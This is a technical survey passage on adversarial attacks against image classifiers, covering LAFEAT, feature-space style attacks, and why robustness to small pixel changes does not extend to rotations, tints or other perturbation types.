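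The attack was tested by running it on one undefended network and showing the resulting images to another, a ResNet-50. The best competing attack used the output loss with the same kind of momentum. Both attacks had a pixel limit of 0.07, or about 18/255.

| Dataset and attacked network | Objective | ResNet-50 wrong | ResNet-50 chose target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | output loss | 84.1% | 42.5% |
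| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | deep features | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | output loss | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | deep features | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | output loss | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | deep features | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the feature objective helped most with making the model predict a chosen class. On ImageNet, it caused many more errors but almost never led the model to predict the chosen class. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet models being less accurate, and to their classes being poorly separated in feature space and arranged differently in each model.

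The table gives results for the best layer only. On CIFAR-10, this was a deep layer in the DenseNet and a middle layer in the VGG. The ranking of layers stayed much the same when the second network changed, so attackers could find a good layer using their own models before trying the real target. Good layers tended to separate the classes well. Attacking them also moved images less in pixel distance but further along the two directions in which the clean data varied most. Inkawhich and colleagues say none of this is conclusive. Their follow-up, *Transferable Perturbations* (2020), describes a transition inside a network from features that suit the task to features specific to the model, and links it to how well attacks transfer.

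Deep features can also improve an existing attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) takes an image that fools one network but not others, then uses inner activations to adjust it until it fools more of them.

These gains on undefended models may not carry over to robust ones. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the strongest black-box attack it tested, Square Attack, succeeded 79.0% of the time on an undefended model and 16.1% on one with simple adversarial training. Square Attack doesn't use deep features, so this is only indirect evidence about feature-guided transfer. A white-box attack on the inner layers of a robust model is a more direct test.

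### From inner layers to pixels

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) reported that the inner layers of adversarially trained models are highly vulnerable to small changes in their activations, even though the models resist small changes to the pixels. An attacker can change the activations only through the pixels, so an attack still has to find an image within the pixel limit that produces the harmful activations.

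LAFEAT, which Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, proposed for white-box attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, looks for such images with the help of an extra classifier. The attacker averages each channel of an inner layer's activations over the image and feeds the averages into one fully connected layer, then trains that layer on ordinary images to predict the class. The defended model's own weights stay fixed. The attack on an image then repeats these steps:

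1. Run x′ through the model to get its output scores z and the inner classifier's scores u. Stop if the model's answer is wrong.
2. Compute the margin of each set of scores, m_z and m_u, by subtracting the highest wrong-class score from the true class's score.
3. Combine the two as (1 − w) · z/m_z + w · u/m_u, where w is between 0 and 1, and compute the cross-entropy loss of the result.
4. Take a signed gradient step with momentum, and project x′ back into the perturbation set.

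If the inner classifier is already wrong, the attack sets w to zero for that step and targets the output. The step size starts at 2ε and shrinks steadily. The attacker tries several values of w because the best one differs between defences. The attacker can then aim at each wrong class in turn. The weakest point was usually the second-to-last residual block, but in one defence it was the sixth from the end.

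Dividing by the margin makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores, like the DLR loss in AutoAttack. The true class then leads by exactly 1 in each set of scores, which keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. The inner classifier also helps because its gradient reaches the pixels without passing through the model's last layers, so it avoids any distortion those layers add to the output gradient.

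Yu and colleagues tested this idea on seven defences with high reported accuracy under PGD. They attacked a single inner block and ignored the output loss. The resulting images often fooled the whole model, because the errors in the inner features carried through to the later layers. A model's inner features can therefore be easy to disturb even when its output loss looks flat.

### LAFEAT and AutoAttack on the same models

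Yu and colleagues then ran the full attack on 20 published CIFAR-10 defences. The table compares AutoAttack with their strongest version of LAFEAT at the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES).

| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping | 53.42% | 53.32% | 0.10 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.94% | 0.14 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.41% | 43.27% | 0.14 |
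| Robust self-training | 59.53% | 59.37% | 0.16 |
| Feature scattering | 36.64% | 35.94% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.45% | 35.14% | 1.31 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 13.42% | 11.09% | 2.33 |

On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.10 points is 10 images and 0.14 points is 14. LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on all 20 models, with its largest lead, 2.33 points, on the stylized defence. The bigger leads came on models whose accuracy AutoAttack had already cut far below what their designers expected. The stylized defence, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 78.68%. AutoAttack lowered that by 65 points, and LAFEAT lowered it by about two more.

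LAFEAT's small leads over AutoAttack on PGD training and TRADES are partly due to more computation. Its strongest version could use up to 100,000 forward passes per image, against about 8,300 for AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues took AutoAttack's scores from its public list. A version of LAFEAT limited to 6,000 passes did almost as well, reducing accuracy to 53.34% on the PGD-trained model and 52.98% on TRADES, so LAFEAT still seems to be the more efficient attack.

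To isolate the contribution of the inner layers, Yu and colleagues ran another experiment on a wide residual network trained with seven-step PGD. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 47.06%, LAFEAT without the inner classifier to 41.21%, and the complete attack to 41.05%. Deep features therefore accounted for 0.16 points of the six-point improvement, and the better loss and search procedure accounted for the rest. Averaged over 14 defences, the inner classifier helped more than any other component, but AutoAttack had already badly weakened about half of those defences.

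The inner maximum in adversarial training covers every image in the perturbation set, regardless of how an attacker finds it. A perfect search during training and testing would therefore have considered any image that LAFEAT finds within the pixel limit. LAFEAT succeeds because the search was incomplete, and adding a new kind of change to the perturbation set would not fix that. For models trained with PGD or TRADES, LAFEAT lowers the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack only slightly, though another attack might lower it further.

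Attacks within the pixel limit still fool both models on almost half the test images, and AutoAttack also finds nearly all of these failures. Weak attacks during training probably explain only some of them. The PGD-trained model that Yang and colleagues examined was far more robust on training images than on test images, which suggests that the main difficulty is making robustness generalize to new images.

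Training the inner layers to resist attack has brought modest gains so far. Yu and colleagues attached classifiers to the residual blocks of their PGD-trained network and trained both these classifiers and the network's output on adversarial examples. Accuracy under the complete LAFEAT attack rose from 41.05% to 41.26%, and clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.5%. They compared only one model of each kind, so the difference in robustness could easily be due to chance. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained models to make their inner layers robust as well. They reported the highest accuracy under PGD at the time and a minor improvement on clean images, but PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

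*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but AutoAttack has no objective on the inner layers. A feature-guided attack is therefore a useful addition when a new defence changes how those layers behave.

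## Why does resistance to small pixel changes not guarantee resistance to other changes?

AutoAttack and LAFEAT search for failures within the pixel limit, where adversarial training is supposed to prevent them. Brightening or rotating a photograph usually changes its pixels by more than the limit allows, and a model that does well within the limit may do badly on the altered photograph.

PGD adversarial training lowers the highest loss inside one perturbation set around each training image, and TRADES penalises changed predictions inside the same set. Many pictures of the same object lie outside that set. Neither objective includes the loss on those pictures, so two models can do equally well in training and behave quite differently on them. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a model resists changes outside the set. Mądry and colleagues did not claim that their training guaranteed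 such resistance, and they called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

The two-input classifier from the earlier sections shows how two models can be equally resistant to small pixel changes but respond differently to a larger change. The image is (0.5, 0.2), its class is +1, and ε is 0.1. With weights (2, −1), the margin is 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 at the worst allowed point. With weights (1, 1), the clean margin is 0.7 and the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.2, which also leaves 0.5. Both sets of weights have a worst-case loss of 0.474, so PGD training on this image does not favor either. Subtracting 0.4 from both inputs, a crude version of darkening a picture, leaves a margin of 0.4 with weights (2, −1), but gives −0.1 and the wrong class with weights (1, 1).

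A real training set restricts the possible weights, because the same weights have to fit thousands of images. Developers also commonly crop and flip the training images at random, which covers some small shifts. But neither the number of images nor the random cropping and flipping puts an upper bound on the loss for an arbitrary tint or rotation.

### How far outside the limit ordinary changes lie

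Adding 30/255 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog brightens the image but leaves the frog easy to recognise. If no value needs clipping, the ℓ∞ distance from the original is 3.75 times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is √3,072 × 30/255, or about 6.5, which is 13 times an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce an even larger ℓ∞ distance. Where a white pixel replaces a black one, each colour value changes by its full range, which is almost 32 times the limit.

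Pixel distances also ignore how a change is arranged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. The ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, has the same problem. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to any single colour value while keeping the ℓ1 limit fixed. On ordinary models, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, although the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. So an ℓ1 limit allows successful attacks that look quite different.

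### Gradients are not the dividing line

Feature-space attacks alter an image's deep features and decode them into a new image, with no limit on pixel changes. They usually follow gradients, so the idea that PGD training protects only against gradient attacks, which people sometimes offer as the reason for this weakness, does not explain it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a closely related procedure to build training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They started from one image and ran gradient descent on its pixels until its deep features resembled those of another image. They kept the colour values valid but set no limit on the distance from the starting image. Some attacks outside the pixel limit need no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found the worst small rotation and shift of an image by trying every combination on a grid in *Adversarial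 Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

| | Inside the pixel limit | Outside the pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | PGD, LAFEAT | copying another image's deep features |
| Uses no gradients | Square Attack | trying every small rotation and shift |

Adversarial training with a pixel limit is meant to stop attacks only inside that limit. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD likewise applies only to searches within a fixed perturbation set. Even if the conjecture is true, a model that resists PGD within that set may not resist a gradient attack that searches a larger or different one.

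### Why a larger limit does not solve the problem

Raising ε can add the changes that matter to the perturbation set, but it can also add images that show a different class. Covering the brightened frog would take an ℓ∞ limit of 30/255, which is large enough to add such images. Uniformly brightening or darkening an image by up to 30 levels produces only 61 versions, including the original, but a limit of 30/255 allows up to about 10⁵⁴⁸⁴ versions because each colour value can change independently.

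In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) examined attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at three limits on pixel changes. At 8/255, the images kept their labels, though some had traces of another class. At 16/255 they were often ambiguous, and at 32/255 their labels had changed completely, with a ship turning into an airplane. The researchers judged this by inspecting a few examples themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues later found, using human labellers, that even 8/255 makes some images unrecognisable.

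Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212 between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. A perturbation limit of 30/255, or about 0.118, is more than half that distance, so the perturbation sets around those two images would overlap, and no classifier could be robust on both.

Tramèr and colleagues generalize this argument. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Pixel distances are not aligned in this sense, so an image can be further from a picture of its own class than from a picture of another class. For such an image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different class. If the developer sets ε to ε\* or less, training does not cover the more distant picture of the same class. If the developer sets ε above ε\*, training teaches the model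 to keep the old label on a picture whose class has changed.

A better distance would avoid the dilemma, but constructing a perfectly aligned one is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance and one labelled picture per class, a program could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled picture. This result does not rule out that a distance only somewhat better than a pixel norm could still be useful.

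### Models that miss real changes

A model trained with too large a limit on pixel changes makes the opposite mistake from the one adversarial examples normally exploit, in that it keeps the same prediction when the image's true class changes. Tramèr and colleagues call an image that causes this mistake an invariance adversarial example, and they built such images from MNIST digits.

Their automated attack slightly rotates and shifts training images of other classes, without changing their labels, and finds the one closest to a given digit. It then changes the digit towards that image as far as the limit allows. The researchers applied this to 100 test digits and also altered 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new class.

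| ℓ∞ limit | Automated attack | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for their main MNIST model. When the automated attack turned digits into different digits within this limit, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while the PGD-trained network never did. Its training had taught it to ignore changes of this size, including those that turned one digit into another.

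A certified model, proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under changes of up to 0.4, did no better. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63%. On the 50 examples made by hand, its predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

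Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of PGD models with limits between 0 and 0.4. The larger the training limit, the less often the models agreed with people on these images, and even models with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. This excessive invariance also extended further beyond the training limit than robustness did. A model trained at 0.3 had very little robustness to PGD at 0.4, but a model trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance examples at 0.3 and above.

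A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still be accurate on the MNIST test set. One proposed explanation is that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, so the test set lacks ambiguous digits. A clue such as the number of bright pixels can then predict the digit 8 quite well, and pixel changes of 0.4 barely affect it, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding random rotations and shifts during training made such clues less useful and brought the models' answers closer to the human labels, but models trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

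These experiments cover only MNIST, with pixel-change limits far above 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large changes. They expect the same problem on other tasks once models can be trained to resist larger changes there.

### Perturbation types that conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data, robustness to one type of change rules out robustness to another. So if one large set of changes is a poor choice, a developer can't always find a model that resists several smaller sets instead.

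"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" uses Tsipras and colleagues' two-class problem, with one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label. One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Another may divide a total change of up to 2 among the features in any way, which is an ℓ1 limit.

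A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker, as before, but the ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features fails against the ℓ∞ attacker but resists the ℓ1 attacker. The sum averages 300 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a total change of 2 makes almost no difference.

Mixing the two strategies does not help. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input labelled +1 and reverses its weak features, while the ℓ1 attacker takes one labelled −1 and reverses its strong feature. Both altered inputs then have a strong feature that looks like class +1 and weak features that look like class −1. They follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 1, and its average error against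 the best attacks of each type is at least one half, which is the error of always predicting the same class.

Tramèr and Boneh also arrange the features in a grid and assume that a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. They give the strong feature a bell-shaped distribution instead of two fixed values. The attacker can then hide the strong feature among the weak ones and make an input of one class look much like an ℓ∞-attacked input of the other. The average error against the two attackers is again close to one half when N is large. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that this setup, which treats rotation as a simple rearrangement of features, is far simpler than real photographs.

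They then trained real networks against one type of change at a time. The ℓ∞ limit was 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, and the spatial attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The table gives approximate accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, spatial | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
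| Against ℓ∞ changes | 71% | 9% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Against spatial changes | 0% | 83% | 0% | 95% |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack and gave almost no protection against the other. This supports the argument from the perturbation set, but it does not show that the two kinds of robustness are incompatible. A CIFAR-10 model trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either. That is about five points below the best accuracy estimated from models trained on each attack separately, so the two kinds of robustness do conflict on CIFAR-10, but much less than in the theorem.

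Results with the ℓ1 attacker differ even more from the theorem. A CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ1 changes kept 66.2% accuracy against them and 53.4% against ℓ∞ changes, a total of 119.6%. But the model trained against ℓ∞ changes kept only 16.4% accuracy against ℓ1 changes.

Training against several attacks also does not cover combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh rotated each image by a fraction of the allowed amount, then changed its pixels by a fraction of the allowed size. Against this mixed attack, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the models had trained on both rotations and pixel changes.

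Gradient masking can make a model appear robust to types of perturbation it wasn't trained on when it isn't. An ℓ∞-trained MNIST model had 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 2, but 14.0% under an attack that uses only the model's decisions. The cause is the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in the first layer of their MNIST model. These filters have zero gradient below the threshold, so PGD gets no information about which dark pixels to brighten, even though the ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to push a dark pixel past the threshold.

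### The case for some transfer

Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to expect adversarial training to help against some changes it did not include. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

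average over images of [ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust, or brittle, if an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class by changing pixels slightly. Models learn brittle features in ordinary training because these features lower the loss as well as any others. Adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on them by training it on images that have been changed in this way.

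"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether brittle features help with classification. The experiment altered each CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary model classified it as a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the image with that class. People would consider most of the labels wrong, yet a new model trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about real images of the new classes.

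They also built a training set from robust features by matching each image's deep features in an adversarially trained model. As a control, they built a second set the same way using an ordinary model. They then trained a model on each set without adversarial training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, limit 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
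| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary, images from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, images from ordinary features | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training images produced a partly robust model without any attack during training. Adversarial examples should also transfer between models that learn similar brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from deliberately mislabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

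A model that has stopped using brittle features should better resist an unfamiliar attack that disturbs those same features. But robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set Δ, so a feature can be robust for one set and brittle for another. Suppose the average red value minus the average green value is +30/255 in one class and −30/255 in another. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can change this difference by at most 16/255, so its sign still identifies the class. A tint that lowers every red value by 20/255 and raises every green value by 20/255 changes the difference by 40/255, which reverses the sign for the first class. Pixel-based adversarial training would still let the model rely on this feature.

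Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical analysis is consistent with this. They study two classes with Gaussian distributions and show that training against ℓ2 changes brings the distance implied by the learned features closer to ℓ2 distance. The model becomes less sensitive in directions where small ℓ2 changes used to have large effects, but this does not imply that it becomes less sensitive to changes in colour or rotation. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than brittle features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether brittle features are useful at all.

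In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) tested the prediction on rotations and shifts. They trained networks on the CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues had built from robust features. These networks were less resistant to rotations and shifts than networks trained on the original photographs, even when the architecture was designed to handle such changes. Part of the difference may come from their lower clean accuracy (for a ResNet-50, 84.8% against 94.8%). Wang and Horne also used ordinary training, so the result is only indirect evidence about models trained with PGD.

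## How does a feature-space attack work, and how do PGD and TRADES models fare against it?

A classifier may learn to rely on a photograph's warmth of colour, contrast and sharpness, which people largely ignore when they name the animal in it. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that searches for a change in style that makes a model misclassify an image, with no limit on the change to any pixel. In one example, a restyled spaniel still looks like a spaniel but differs from the original by up to 121/255 in a colour value, about 15 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The 2021 version, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, reports how models trained with PGD and TRADES respond to the attack.

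The attack uses an encoder f, which turns an image into deep features, and a decoder g, which turns features back into an image. Between the two, the attacker applies a change a to the features. If M is the classifier under attack and A the set of allowed changes, the attacker looks for

max over a in A of loss(M(g(a(f(x)))), y)

This has the same form as the inner maximum in adversarial training. If the encoder and decoder return their input unchanged, and A contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most ε, the attack is an ordinary pixel attack. The style attack differs only in its choice of f, g and A.

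### Style as channel statistics

The encoder consists of the first layers of VGG-19, a pretrained image classifier whose weights stay fixed. The attacker therefore alters VGG-19's features, not those of the model under attack. LAFEAT, the feature-guided attack that stays within the pixel limit, instead uses the defended model's own inner layers.

A layer's activations come in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. For a channel B with height H and width W, Xu and colleagues compute the mean and the standard deviation over all positions:

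μ = (1/HW) Σ B(h, w)

σ = √( (1/HW) Σ (B(h, w) − μ)² )

They treat these two numbers as the channel's style, following Huang and Belongie's 2017 method for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. The remaining information, the arrangement of high and low values across the grid, is the content.

The main version of the attack, feature augmentation, multiplies each channel's deviations from the mean by one factor, s, and the mean itself by another, m:

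a(B)(h, w) = s · (B(h, w) − μ) + m · μ

Suppose a channel has only four positions, with activations (1, 2, 3, 6). The mean is 3 and the deviations are (−2, −1, 0, 3). With s = 1.5 and m = 1/1.5, the deviations become (−3, −1.5, 0, 4.5) and the mean becomes 2, so the new channel is (−1, 0.5, 2, 6.5). Its standard deviation rises from about 1.87 to 2.81. The shape stays the same because the gaps between neighbouring values all grow by a factor of 1.5, from 1, 1 and 3 to 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5.

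In most tests, each factor can range from 1/1.5 to 1.5. The paper states this as a limit of ln 1.5 on the logarithm of the factor, which treats enlarging and shrinking alike. Targeted attacks use a wider range, from 1/2 to 2. For CIFAR-10, the encoder stops at a layer with 128 channels, so the attacker adjusts only 256 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a pixel attack, but each of the 256 can affect the whole picture.

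The other version, feature interpolation, takes its styles from real images. The attacker chooses k images as prototypes and can give the altered image any weighted average of their channel means and any weighted average of their channel standard deviations. If a channel has a mean of 2 in one prototype and 6 in another, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 give it a mean of 5. The same weights apply to every channel, so the attacker can't set each channel separately. Xu and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, and they used feature augmentation unless they stated otherwise.

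The visible changes depend on which statistics the attack alters and how deep the encoder is. In the paper's sample images, altering only the means mostly changed the background and overall colour tone, while altering only the standard deviations affected relative colour and the shape of the object. Deeper encoders produced changes to outlines and textures as well as colours. "Style" is therefore a loose name for what the attacker controls, since an object's shape can matter to its class.

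### Turning features back into an image

A classifier accepts only images, so the attacker needs a decoder that can turn altered features into a believable picture. Xu and colleagues train one in advance on pairs of training images from the same class. The encoder processes both images, and each channel of the first then takes on the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the second. If the first image has the channel (1, 2, 3, 6), and the second has a mean of 5 and half the first's standard deviation, the combined channel is (4, 4.5, 5, 6.5). The decoder turns the combined features into an image, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the sum of two losses:

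- Content loss: the distance between the combined features and the features that the encoder finds in the decoded image.
- Style loss: the difference between the decoded image and the second image in their channel means and standard deviations, added up over several layers of the encoder.

The paper assumes that two images of the same class have the same content and differ only in style. That is a strong assumption, since two photographs of dogs can show different breeds in different poses. The decoder can still learn something useful when the assumption is false, because the combined features keep the first image's arrangement and take only channel statistics from the second.

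### Searching for a harmful style

With the encoder and decoder fixed, the attack on one image repeats these steps:

1. Scale the image's features with the current factors and decode them.
2. Run the decoded image through the classifier to get the adversarial loss, which measures how far the classifier is from making the desired mistake.
3. Run the same image through the encoder to get the content loss.
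4. Compute the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the logarithms of the factors, and cap each entry at 10/√n, where n is the number of variables.
5. Update the factors with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and keep them within their limits.

The attack includes a content loss because the decoder can't reproduce every set of features. In the worked channel, the new first value is −1, but no image can produce it because the encoder's last operation replaces negative values with zero. Penalising such mismatches steers the search towards features that the decoder can reproduce accurately. Xu and colleagues first tried PGD's signed steps, but these led to a large content loss.

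The attacker needs the gradients of the defended model, as in white-box PGD, and submits an ordinary image. PGD and the style attack therefore assume the same knowledge and access but differ in the perturbation set.

### Results on PGD and TRADES models

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues attacked one model trained with PGD and one trained with TRADES, using all the test images.

| Test images | PGD-trained model | TRADES model |
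|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.84% | 84.97% |
| Under PGD | 41.43% | 54.02% |
| Encoded and decoded, no style change | 77.35% | 84.01% |
| Under the feature-space attack | 7.05% | 8.64% |

The third row is a control in which images pass through the encoder and decoder without an attack. This blurs or shifts some pixels, which might be enough to make a model fail. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain the failures under attack. After the search for a harmful style, both models misclassified roughly nine in ten of the images they had classified correctly in the control.

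The control also shows that a large change to a few pixels can be harmless to these models if it was not chosen to mislead them. On the PGD-trained model, the decoded images had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.19 from the originals, about six times the usual limit of 8/255, and did almost no harm. The attack increased the ℓ∞ distance to 0.27 and the ℓ2 distance from 1.85 to 4.08.

Because 0.27 is between eight and nine times the limit that Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained for, none of this contradicts their claims or shows that PGD missed something inside the limit.

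PGD is the only pixel attack in the comparison. AutoAttack would have been a harder test, but it typically lowers such models' accuracy by about three points more than PGD does. The gap here is more than 34 points, so using AutoAttack would hardly change the conclusion.

The strength of the style attack is a bigger problem, because a change of 8/255 in a colour value and a factor of 1.5 in a channel's statistics have no common unit. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that the style attack is better than PGD, and Xu and colleagues say they don't claim it is. They chose the factor of 1.5 and did not report results for these two models at smaller factors, so it is unclear how much style change it takes to make the models fail.

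The paper also does not identify the exact models. The TRADES model's clean accuracy matches the published model's, but the PGD-trained model is more than nine points less accurate on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' wide network. The PGD-trained model may be a smaller network or the product of a weaker training run. Since the TRADES model had a similar result, a poor choice of model is unlikely to have caused the failure.

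### Other defences and detectors

The attack did as much damage to other defences of the time. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it cut the accuracy of Adaption, a variant of adversarial training, from 84.84% to 2.56%, while PGD cut it to 52.84%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of Pixel-DP, a certified defence, from 44.3% to zero. This doesn't contradict Pixel-DP's proof, which covers only small pixel changes.

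For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues chose a network that combines adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise from its features. They attacked 1,000 randomly selected images.

| Test on ImageNet | Unaltered | PGD | Decoder only | Feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, first answer correct | 61.25% | 42.60% | 64.68% | 11.41% |
| Untargeted, first answer correct | 61.25% | 12.50% | 64.00% | 1.25% |
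| Untargeted, correct class in top five | 78.12% | 27.15% | 82.37% | 1.25% |

In the untargeted test, PGD had already reduced the model's accuracy to 12.50%, so there was little room for the style attack to lower it further. The attacks differ more in the targeted test. At this resolution the decoder alone makes much larger changes, with an ℓ2 distance of about 45 in the untargeted test, compared with 55 after the attack. Most of the pixel distance therefore comes from the decoder redrawing the picture, which slightly improved the model's accuracy.

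Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect adversarial examples instead. One of them, The Odds Are Odd, adds random noise to an image and measures how the activations near the model's output change. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.61% of PGD examples but only 0.04% of the restyled images, less than the 0.95% of ordinary images it flagged by mistake. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.30% of the restyled images but also wrongly flagged 19.20% of ordinary ones.

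Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a detector that examines deep features directly, caught at most 5.42% of restyled images. But it also caught at most 11.32% of PGD examples, so it is a less informative test. The style attack bypassed another detector, The Odds Are Odd, without any adjustment. That result is more striking, although other researchers had already bypassed the detector in 2019 with an attack designed for the purpose.

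### Do the altered images keep their class?

An unrestricted adversarial example is valid only if people still see the original class. Xu and colleagues tested image quality by asking 110 participants, ten for each of 11 attack strengths, to compare original ImageNet photographs with their restyled versions. Participants saw 50 pairs for three seconds each and picked the more realistic image in each pair. On average, they picked the restyled version 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

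The average covers strengths from no style change to the factor of 1.5. The table shows six of these strengths, along with the accuracy of the undefended ResNet-50 that the images were meant to fool.

| Largest factor | Chose the restyled image | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.1 | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| 1.2 | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| 1.3 | 43.2% | 9.4% |
| 1.4 | 39.2% | 6.3% |
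| 1.5 | 35.8% | 4.7% |

At a factor of 1.1, people could barely tell the images apart, and the undefended model lost about a third of its accuracy. At 1.5, the strength used in the untargeted tests of robust models, participants picked out the original almost two-thirds of the time. With 500 judgements at each strength, that is too far from 50% to be chance. The restyled images were often believable, but the paper's description of them as "largely imperceptible" doesn't fit its result at this strength.

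Participants in the study were also asked whether the restyled images looked realistic, not which class they showed. An image can look like a real photograph but no longer show its original class. A direct test would show people each altered image alone and ask them to choose its class, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for AutoAttack. The study also used ImageNet photographs and an undefended model, so it doesn't directly cover the small CIFAR-10 images that fooled the PGD and TRADES models.

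Xu and colleagues also measured how far the attack moved the content features. They first subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which removes the two statistics that the attacker may change. If the decoder rendered the new style perfectly, this distance would be zero. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, it was 43.4 for the style attack, 41.7 for PGD and 25.1 for the decoder alone. The paper presents the similarity to PGD as a sign that the changes are mild, but the attack still changed the content features, so part of its success may come from changes other than style.

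Still, these numbers are not evidence that the class usually changed, since PGD examples had about the same feature distance and mostly keep their class. The paper's sample images are also easy to recognise, and in direct comparisons, participants preferred the style attack's images to those of four other attacks without a pixel limit at least 67% of the time. Most of the restyled images are probably valid, but no one labelled them, so the true robust accuracy could be somewhat higher than 7% or 9%.

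### Training on one attack and testing on another

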